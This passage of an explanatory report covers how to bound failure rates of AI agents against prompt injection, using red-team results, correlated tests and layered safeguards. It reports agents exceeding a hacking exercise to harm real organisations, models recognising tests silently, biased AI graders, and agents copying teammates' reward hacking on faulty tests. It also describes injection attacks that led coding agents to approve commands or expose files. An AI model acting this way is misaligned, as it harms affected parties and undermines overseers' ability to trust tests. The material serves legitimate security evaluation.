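> We expect to lose up to $400 a day to improper refunds, if we get about 40 improper requests a day and they resemble the ones we tested. We cannot lose more than $2,000 a day, as long as every refund goes through the cap and the agent cannot change the cap.

### What each limit assumes and costs

Each condition introduced by "provided that" needs its own argument. The limit has to be configured correctly and stay that way. Sourcegraph's coding agent, Amp, ran commands on an approved list without asking for permission, but it could also edit the settings file that held the list. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how an attacker used prompt injection to make Amp approve malicious commands.

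There must also be no other route to the same effect, such as the `ping` command in the attack on Claude Code. Another coding agent, Devin, had a tool for making a test web page public. An attacker's instructions led Devin to start a web server that exposed all its files and then use the tool to make that server public.

| Limit | What the agent cannot do | Provided that | What a tighter limit costs |
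|---|---|---|---|
| Missing credentials | Issue a refund | No file it can read holds a working password, and no other agent will pay on its behalf | Staff must pay every refund themselves |
| Spending cap | Pay out over $2,000 a day | Vouchers and store credit count too, the clock is right, and a restart doesn't reset the total | Genuine refunds stop when the total reaches the cap |
| Sandbox | Read files outside one folder | The boundary has no flaw, and nobody has put secrets in the folder | Tasks that need other files fail |
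| Recipient allowlist | Email anyone off the list | The check covers every address field, and the agent can't edit the list | New customers and suppliers get no reply |

A sandbox restricts what the agent can reach, but Qu and colleagues note that it can't prevent harmful actions within the permissions it grants. For example, an agent confined to one folder can still delete everything in it.

Adding checks made agents less useful in one evaluation but not in another. When Hong and colleagues added their checks, agents completed at least as many tasks as before, and the in-car assistant's success rate rose from 59% to 72%. They think this is because a blocked agent received an error message identifying the rule it had broken, and could try something else. But when Yin blocked every high-risk call whose target the gate couldn't identify, completion of AgentDojo's travel tasks fell from 76%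 with no defence to 55%.

The difference probably lies in how well the limit matches what the firm wants. An airline wants to refuse every cancellation of a flight that has already flown, so a check for this blocks nothing useful. A list of approved payees only approximates the people the user means to pay. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a new landlord who isn't on the list, and the gate blocks the payment.

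Tightening a probabilistic control can also make the agent less useful. The strictest gate that Ray tested reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. Ray recommends reporting a guardrail's miss rate together with the share of harmless actions it blocks, because a gate that blocked every action would have a miss rate of zero.

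The shop has to make the same choice about its cap. Reducing it to $1,000 would halve the worst daily loss. But if customers are owed $1,500 in genuine refunds on an ordinary day, the agent would stop paying before they had all been refunded. Anyone who got enough improper refunds past the classifier could make it stop even sooner.

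## Turning test results into failure rates

The charity's testers sent 300 attack emails, and none worked. The author concluded that at most 1 in 100 such emails would succeed, using a short calculation that applies to any test run in which no attack succeeds.

Suppose each attack succeeds with the same probability $p$, however the others turned out. The chance that all $n$ attacks fail is then $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were high, a clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out every value of $p$ that gives a clean run less than a 5% chance, so the bound is the value that gives exactly 5%:

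$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The shortcut $3/n$ works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 attacks the bound is 0.99%, or about 1%.

Authors report this as "at most 1%, with 95% confidence". Strictly, the 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above 1%, a set of tests like this would show no failures less than 5% of the time. That is different from being 95% sure that this particular agent's rate is at most 1%. The difference hardly matters here, because an author who began by thinking every rate equally likely would also end up 95% sure. It matters a lot when the author has good reason to expect a high or low rate before testing.

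Under the $3/n$ shortcut, bounding a failure rate at 1 in a million takes three million tests with no failures. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports its tests of the model, Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterise well, and calls this an inherent limitation of testing behaviour.

### When a few attacks succeed

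If some attacks work, the author can use a method that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It finds the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer successes in $n$ attacks would have only a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

With $k = 0$ this is the formula for a clean run. For 300 attacks it gives:

| Successful attacks | Observed rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
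|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

Testers who see three successful attacks and report "a 1% failure rate" therefore leave out a lot. They also can't fix the flaw behind one of those attacks and then remove it from the count, because the fix produces a different system that they haven't tested yet.

The method can also give a two-sided 95% interval, by allowing a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute told Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The observed rate is 21%, and the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 10% to 36%. This interval applies only to runs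 set up in the same way, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off.

Intervals also help authors avoid reading too much into small differences. In one of the system card's tests, an automated attacker made 2,800 attempts to hijack each model while it operated a computer through its screen. Two attempts worked against Fable 5.1 and five against Claude Opus 5. The intervals for the success rates are 0.01% to 0.26% and 0.06% to 0.42%, and Anthropic says the difference can't be told apart from noise.

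However, all five successes against Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios in the test. The formulas assume that the attempts are independent, and these clearly weren't.

### Thirty scenarios run ten times

The charity has the same problem because its testers reused ideas. Suppose they had 30 ideas and sent ten versions of each. If the ten versions of an idea always succeed or fail together, the testers have only 30 independent results, and the bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/30}$, or 9.5%. If the versions are as independent as 300 separate ideas, the bound is 1%. The correct bound is somewhere between these two figures.

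Statisticians describe how alike the runs are with a correlation $r$. It is 0 when one run's result tells you nothing about the others in its scenario, and 1 when all the runs in a scenario come out the same. With $m$ runs per scenario, the design effect is the factor by which the repetition shrinks the evidence:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)r, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{D}$$

With ten runs per scenario and $r = 0.5$, the design effect is 5.5. The 300 emails then provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, so the bound is 5.3%.

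| $r$ | Equivalent independent tests | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Confidence that at most 1 in 100 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% | 42% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 26% |

The charity's author lowered the confidence from 95% to 80% to allow for the reused ideas. The table shows that this amounts to assuming $r$ is about 0.1, which looks optimistic for ten versions of one idea.

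The design effect is an approximation here, because it describes the spread of an average, not the chance of a run with no failures. Another common model gives each scenario its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With $r = 0.5$, that model gives a bound of 3.4%, so the bound depends on the shape of the variation across scenarios as well as on $r$.

A test with no failures can't reveal the correlation $r$, because $r$ measures whether failures cluster in the same scenarios. A system whose scenarios all fail independently once in a thousand runs could easily produce 300 clean results, and so could one that almost always fails in a few scenarios the testers happened to leave out.

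An author can estimate $r$ from a similar test that did produce failures. Anthropic ran 110 browser scenarios ten times each against Fable 5.1 without its safeguards, and 29 attacks succeeded. If the successes had been independent, they would have fallen in about 26 different scenarios, but they fell in only 10. Fitting the beta model gives an $r$ of roughly 0.4. With the strongest safeguards switched on, none of the 1,100 attacks succeeded. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.3% if the runs were independent and 2.7% if all ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome. Using the unprotected system's 0.4 would give about 1.3%, but safeguards may remove the scattered failures and leave a scenario that fails every time, which would make $r$ higher. An author with no good source for $r$ should assume it is 1.

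For the same reason, the charity would have learned far more from 300 different ideas than from 30 ideas sent ten times each. Repetition also inflates counts of successful attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that many successful attacks by a red team (people hired to attack a system) may be one attack found repeatedly. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say that estimating bounds from dependent agent runs is an open problem.

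### What happens after many attempts

A rate per attack means little until the author says how many attacks to expect. If each one independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attacks works is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 200 attacks succeeds is 87%. An agent that answers email from strangers might receive 200 attacks in a day.

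Some developers now publish results for repeated attempts. The security firm Gray Swan built a prompt injection benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, taken from public competitions. The figures below are from the Fable 5.1 system card.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

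Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result after 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most models were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their specific protections against prompt injection, so a finished product might do better.

An attacker's chance of success usually grows more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on an older model in a Gray Swan benchmark had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The likely reason is that some scenarios failed quickly while others resisted every attack. An attacker who can't switch from a well-protected target may therefore fail all 200 times, even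 when the average success rate across targets is 1%.

### An attacker doesn't face the average

A low average success rate is reassuring only if attackers can't choose their targets. Suppose a firm's agent handles 100 types of scenario, and attacks always succeed in one of them and never in the rest, so the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who finds the weak type succeeds every time, and can tell others about it. Testers who try 30 of the types at random have a 70% chance of missing the weak one, and running each of the 30 ten times doesn't make them more likely to find it.

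Fable 5.1's 1.0% result on the Gray Swan benchmark combines 4.1% for tasks where the agent operates a screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use, so an attacker who knows these figures will target the screen tasks.

Anthropic also reports a coding test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The model had a safeguard that inspects what tools return before the model acts on it. Overall, 2.05% of attempts succeeded. If that rate had applied everywhere, the attacker would have got through at least once in 39 or 40 of the scenarios. It got through in 18, where its success rate averaged 4.6%, and failed all 200 times in each of the other 22, so the overall rate doesn't describe either group.

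The average also changes when the list of cases changes. In July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. In September the figure was 4.8% for the same model. The later results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the testers now let an older model answer whenever a safety classifier blocked a request.

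For honest mistakes, the average failure rate is the right figure as long as the test contains each kind of task in roughly the proportion that users ask for it. For attacks, an author should also report the failure rate in the worst type of scenario and the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded at least once. That share rises with the number of attempts per scenario, so the author should report that number too.

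### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Even the worst scenario in a test shows only what happened with the attacks somebody tried. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested two defences that change the model's prompt. The fixed attacks supplied with AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human attackers also beat one defence 265 times and the other 178 times.

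Other defences have done badly too, not just these two. Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve published defences they attacked. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) also cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who got past each of eight prompt injection defences more than half the time. The attackers in such studies often know more about the model and its defences than an outsider would. Still, a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will stop someone who can change the attacks.

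Gray Swan has since trained a stronger version of its automated attacker, and Anthropic ran both versions on the same 40 coding scenarios. The table shows the results with the safeguard on: the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
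| Claude Opus 5 | 0.39%, 11 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |

If the earlier attacker's 8,000 attempts had been independent, the confidence interval around 2.05% would have run from about 1.7% to 2.4%. The stronger attacker's result is far outside that interval, and running the earlier attacker more times would never have revealed this. The ranking of the two models also reversed under the stronger attacker, so an author can't avoid the problem by claiming only that one model is more robust than the other.

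Anthropic describes this test as deliberately permissive. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test, and real attackers rarely get 200 tries without anyone noticing. The 12.80% is probably too high for an ordinary outsider, but an author could cite it as a stress-test result for an attacker with that much practice.

The software developer Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts at prompt injection. The formula for a run with no failures would put the success rate below 0.05%, but that bound applies at best to the people who took part and the methods they used. Willison points out that someone with a more sophisticated approach could still succeed, and advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

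### Different inputs, and a different system

A test also has to resemble the agent's real work. In August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of direct attacks, where the user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 3.77%, about 75 times as high, when the instructions were hidden in material that the agent read through a tool. The first figure would therefore be badly wrong for an email agent. Even the second was measured in OpenAI's test environments, so it is not the chance of a breach in a particular business.

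Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document. But according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), it became less resistant to injections in text that users paste in themselves. If the charity's staff copy donors' emails into a chat window, the improved scores on web pages and tools don't apply to those emails.

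The tested system may not be what its name suggests. Without the extra safeguard, the earlier coding attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1. But an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced 95% of the responses, because a classifier for cyber-related content diverted requests to it. None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier determined which requests those were, and they may have been easier to resist, so the result doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is nearly immune. An honest claim would cover the whole system, including the diversions to Opus 4.8.

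### Errors in counting failures

Somebody, or some program, has to decide which runs were failures. Let $s$ be the share of real failures that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is $p$, the grader will report a rate of

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

If a grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, a reported failure rate of 2% implies a true rate of about 1.3%. When every result is clean, the author can divide the bound by $s$, the share of failures the grader catches. If the charity's grader catches 80% of leaks, 300 clean results support a bound of 1.2%, before any allowance for repeated ideas.

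To estimate $s$, the author can plant known failures among the transcripts. If the grader catches all of 20 planted failures, the author can conclude with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 86% of failures like those. People often check by hand only the runs that the grader flagged. This removes false alarms but does not find the failures it missed, so they should also read a random sample of the runs that passed.

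A language model is a convenient grader, but it may be biased. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. In its browser test, Anthropic used a program to check whether each attack had succeeded. A program doesn't have this bias, but it can only detect the effects its designers thought of.

Failures can also go uncounted because the transcripts that contain them are never graded. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the AI agent Anthropic relied on for the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found the missing set while preparing files for an outside evaluator. A later scan of about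 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The definition of a successful attack matters as much as the grader's accuracy. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?*, describe a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* reports 8,648 successes in more than 272,000 attempts, or about 3%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. These rates are too low for the charity's purposes, because it can't take back a disclosed record whether or not its staff notice the disclosure.

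### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in use. Suppose the charity's agent passes all 300 test emails, but recognises nine in ten of them as tests and is careful with those. Only the other 30 show how it behaves in use, so at best the results support an upper bound of 9.5% on its failure rate. More tests of the same kind would lower that bound only slowly, and they wouldn't lower it at all if the agent recognised every test.

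Reading an agent's output isn't enough to tell whether it recognised a test. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5.1's internal activity, it found signs that the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Nobody can yet reliably quantify its effect, so an author should leave it out of the interval and state it as a separate doubt about the claim. This doubt matters more for claims about a model's own motives than for claims about prompt injection, where the malicious intent comes from the attacker.

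### Combining tests with prior belief

At $r = 0.5$, the charity's tests justify only 42% confidence that at most 1 in 100 attack emails works. The author may have other grounds for confidence, such as the same agent's record of withstanding attacks at other charities. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine existing confidence with new evidence, but it normally requires a prior distribution, which assigns a degree of belief to every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone can defend a prior in that much detail.

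Reliability engineers have developed a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the one or two beliefs they can justify, and many prior distributions will fit those beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes how the method updates all of these distributions on the evidence and gives the least favourable result.

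*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) describes two kinds of belief an author might start from. The first is a degree of confidence that the system will never fail in a given way, which suits a short program. The second is a degree of confidence that the failure rate is below some figure, which an author will need if the guard is a language model.

Suppose the charity's author is 70% confident, before testing, that at most 1 in 500 attack emails works. The worst prior that fits this belief puts the whole 70% at exactly 1 in 500, the highest rate it allows. It puts the other 30% just above 1 in 100, where the claim is false but a clean run is as likely as it can be. After the equivalent of 55 independent clean tests, the confidence that at most 1 in 100 works is

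$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.998^{55}}{0.7 \times 0.998^{55} + 0.3 \times 0.99^{55}} \approx 78\%$$

This result is close to the author's original 80%, but a reviewer can now see what it depends on. If the reviewer thinks the other charities' records justify only 50% confidence, the result falls to 61%. With 300 truly independent tests, the original belief would have led to 96%.

If the author had started with 70% confidence in the claim itself, that at most 1 in 100 works, the conservative answer would stay at 70% after any number of clean tests. The 70% could all lie at exactly 1 in 100 and the other 30% just above it, and no test can separate the two. For clean tests to raise that confidence, the author needs some grounds for believing that the system is better than the claim requires.

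Allowing for dependent tests makes the assessment stricter still. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, for some starting beliefs, conservative confidence must eventually fall as clean runs accumulate. Even a small failure rate would sooner or later produce a failure in independent runs, so an extremely long clean record can suggest that the runs are merely repeating the first result, which they could do indefinitely without revealing a failure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) provides conservative bounds for anyone willing to state how likely they think such dependence is.

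The results are much better for the short program that enforces the charity's one-record limit. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, draws on worst-case calculations by Strigini and Povyakalo for software that engineers are at least 90% confident has no faults. The chance that such software completes a long series of demands without failure is well above 90% once it has completed more than a tenth of the series. If the charity has that confidence in its program, and the program has handled 1,000 emails correctly, the chance that it handles the next 9,000 correctly is about 93% or more, even on the worst assumptions about how it might fail.

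## Combining several layers of defence

Developers usually put several defences around an agent, and the usual argument for doing so is a multiplication. If one classifier misses 10% of harmful actions and another also misses 10%, then both together should miss only 10% of 10%, or 1%. The exact formula for the joint miss rate is

$$P_{\text{joint}} = p_1 \times P(\text{layer 2 misses} \mid \text{layer 1 missed})$$

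where $p_1$ is the miss rate of layer 1. Multiplying the two miss rates replaces the last term with $p_2$, layer 2's miss rate over all harmful actions. This assumes independence: an action that got past layer 1 is no more likely than any other to get past layer 2.

How much protection several layers add depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the failures always coincide, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

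### Why layers fail together

Reliability engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one event disables several components, such as a power cut that stops both a pump and its backup. For an agent, the cause might be a gap in a log that two monitors both read, or a fault in the one language model that both monitors run on. The beta factor, which the international standard IEC 61508 uses for such failures, is the share $\beta$ of a component's failures that take the others down too. For two similar layers with miss rate $p$,

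$$P_{\text{joint}} \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

If two layers each have a miss rate of 10% and the beta factor is 10%, their joint miss rate is 1.8%, compared with 1% if they failed independently. With the same beta factor and miss rates of 1%, the joint rate is 0.11% instead of 0.01%, about eleven times as high. Common causes therefore matter more as the individual layers get better.

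Layers that share no components can still fail together, because some cases are hard for all of them. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) traces this point to Eckhardt and Lee, who showed in 1985 that if some inputs are harder than others, that is enough to make separately developed programs fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that such programs did not fail independently.

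Suppose one harmful action in ten is hard to recognise, and each of two judges misses 70% of the hard ones and 4% of the rest. Each judge then misses 10.6% overall. Even if the judges err independently on every single action, they jointly miss 49% of the hard actions and 0.16% of the others, which comes to 5.0%. Multiplying the overall rates gives 1.1%. In general, if $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the chances that each layer misses a particular action,

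$$P_{\text{joint}} = p_1 p_2 + \text{Cov}(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

The covariance is positive when the same actions are hard for both layers. It can be zero or negative when different actions are hard for each layer, which is a good reason to combine different kinds of layer.

### Five layers tested on the same actions

Yang tested this on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should be blocked. The rule layer had 174 text patterns. The four judges were language models: GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each layer processed every action and returned "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", which sends the action to a human.

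The rule layer missed 75 of the 560 harmful actions (13.4%), and Opus missed 59 (10.5%). Multiplying their miss rates gives about 8 actions that both would miss, and both missed 7. Haiku also missed 59, so the same calculation gives about 6 actions (1.1%) that both Haiku and Opus would miss, but both missed 29 (5.2%).

The rules missed 12% of the actions that Opus missed, about their usual rate. Haiku missed 49% of them, nearly five times its usual rate.

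Yang expresses such results as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is how many independent layers would produce the observed joint miss rate if each had the stack's average miss rate $g$ (the geometric mean):

$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

Haiku and Opus together are equivalent to $\ln 0.0518 / \ln 0.1054 = 1.32$ layers, with a 95% interval of 1.16 to 1.49, so the second judge added about a third of an independent layer. The table gives the joint misses out of 560, with the equivalent layers in brackets.

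| Stack | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 (1.32) | 35 (1.32) |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 (1.40) | 27 (1.34) |
| Rules and Opus | 7 (2.06) | 7 (2.09) |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 (1.80) | 10 (1.88) |
| All four judges | 5 (1.79) | 19 (1.65) |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 (2.25) | 2 (2.77) |

The measure needs careful interpretation when layers have very different miss rates. If "review" counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed only 8 actions. Even if Opus had missed all 8 too, the formula would have given 1.31, so 1.40 is close to the value for complete overlap.

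A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to what it added to the other layers. Yang took each set of three judges, counted how many of their joint misses another layer would catch, and summed the counts over the four sets. When "review" counted as a miss, the rule layer caught 86 of these misses in total and a fourth judge caught 22. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that the three judges had missed.

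These results may not hold for every set of rules. The rule layer missed 53% of the harmful actions in one of the three collections the actions came from, which the rules weren't written for. It missed about 6% in the other two, but its developers had tuned it on one of these and added rules after the other exposed gaps. Yang also ran the rules and three of the judges on another team's collection, where every layer missed most of the harmful actions. Pairings of the rules with a judge were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence on that collection.

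Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges, but the intervals were too wide to establish independence. It is also unclear why the judges overlap so much. Difficult cases explain between 32% and 62% of the excess overlap, depending on how Yang measured difficulty.

The test's main limit is that no attacker adapted to the layers. The 1.3% joint miss rate for rules and Opus applies to actions like those in the test, and an author can't claim it holds against an attacker who adapts.

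### Counting escalations and checking versions

GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more often than any other layer. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a human stops all of those, which makes it the most accurate judge, but an ordinary 9.8% if "review" counts as a miss. Yang lists five conclusions that were reversed by the choice of how to count "review", although some only became weaker. For example, of the 21 actions that the three Claude judges missed and GPT-5.5 seemed to catch, GPT-5.5 blocked only 13 and sent the other 8 to a human.

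The right way to count depends on the human. GPT-5.5 let 8 harmful actions through, so if reviewers wrongly approve a share $h$ of the harmful actions they receive, the total number of misses is

$$8 + 47h$$

Reviewers who miss half would bring the miss rate to 5.6%. An author who hasn't measured $h$ should give both extremes.

For the Opus judge, Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches of actions. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was a log field that named the model. The substitutions affected 79% of the harmful actions in one collection and 32% in another.

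A judge's miss rate can change a lot between model versions, so an author who quotes one version's rate for another could be badly wrong. In separate runs, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions and Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, though the conditions also differed somewhat. The overlap between judges was similar with either version.

### Panels of AI judges

Other studies have found the same overlap on different tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The design-effect formula, which discounts repeated test runs, also works for judges and gives

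$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

The panel therefore provided about as much information as two independent judges, and at that correlation, adding more judges could never make it equivalent to more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges. Some of the questions were ambiguous, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. But even on the questions where people mostly agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

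Using judges from different companies may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Similarly, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from another model family shared no fewer errors with the original judge.

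Mixing strong and weak models provided more independent information. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, slightly less often than the three leading models (93.3%).

Voting results make layered defences look worse than they are. In a vote, a wrong majority can overrule the one judge that is right, whereas in most agent defences any layer can block an action. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, but at least one model was right on 98% of the questions. For a layered defence, the relevant figure is how often every layer is wrong. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their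 errors were independent.

### Attacking the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open model, and had an adaptive automated attacker try to make it answer 100 harmful requests. The best safeguard, a classifier, let through only 3% of attacks, so they also tested the other six without it.

When the attacker targeted those six safeguards together, it succeeded 57% of the time. The best of the six had let through 65% by itself, so combining them lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points. The separate tests had suggested a drop of 18 points, because 47% of attempts succeeded against every safeguard when the six were attacked one at a time.

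The assembled stack also refused more harmless requests than separate tests of its safeguards suggested. Vicuna refused 8% of these requests with no safeguards. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the requests were refused by at least one of them, but the stack refused 83%. Some safeguards changed the prompt or the way the model answered, and together they caused refusals that none had caused alone.

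The seven safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, but Alotaibi and Ahmed found a simpler explanation than shared weaknesses, which is that some requests were easier to get answered. When they ran the same attack twice with no safeguard, both runs also succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that.

Even the classifier's 3% failure rate depended on the attacker. Another automated attacker, with a thirtieth of the search effort, got past it 19% of the time. The models are old and small, so these rates are weak evidence about current products. The method still applies, though, and an author who makes a claim about attackers needs to test the assembled system against them.

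### Agents that check one another

When agents work in a team, one agent's failure can cause another's. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Vaid told them not to write code just to pass a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

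Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that later saw the cheat, 59 also cheated, although in nearly every case the record showed that the reviewer had rejected it. An author who multiplied the 7% by the reviewer's miss rate would expect about 4 accepted cheats in 10,000 jobs. If a third of the agents cheat, the same reviewer would let through about 20 in 10,000.

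In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings reduced cheating when they came early enough. When a team's record included one cheater and had no labels showing which work the system had accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12 agents, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

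These results may not apply to every model or task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a coding problem with one faulty test. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The reviewer also performed well, so the study doesn't show that checkers pick up the habit of cheating from the agents they check. Still, the study shows that someone writing an assurance argument can't use an agent's failure rate from tests in which it worked alone if the agent will see other agents' work once deployed.

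### Models of the remaining risk

So far, the layers have all checked the same actions, and one catch was enough. In other designs each layer has a different job, and all of them must succeed. Bensalem and colleagues describe a robot with one layer that checks whether a plan follows its instructions, another that checks whether conditions are suitable, and a third that prevents collisions. If the layers succeed with probabilities $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$, then whatever the correlation between them,

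$$P(\text{safe}) \ge p_U + p_O + p_F - 2$$

If safety depends on all three layers working, and each works in 99% of runs, then at least 97% of runs are safe. The proportion is higher when failures coincide, because fewer runs then contain a failure.

Bensalem and colleagues also offer a tighter bound that adds the rates at which each pair of layers fails together, but this bound is wrong. If the three layers each fail 1% of the time and always together, the bound gives 100% safety, but the true figure is 99%. Adding only two of the three pairwise rates would be valid. The exact figure requires each layer's success rate given that the earlier layers succeeded. Nobody can calculate these rates from an agent's design, so they have to come from tests.

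*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) goes further by proposing a score for the risk itself. For each path to a failure, it multiplies the threat's frequency, how reachable and exploitable the system is, the severity of the outcome and how far the damage spreads. It then divides the result by the effectiveness of the controls, defined as the chance of catastrophe without the controls divided by the chance with them. Estimating this also requires the rates at which attacks spread and at which defenders detect, contain and recover from them.

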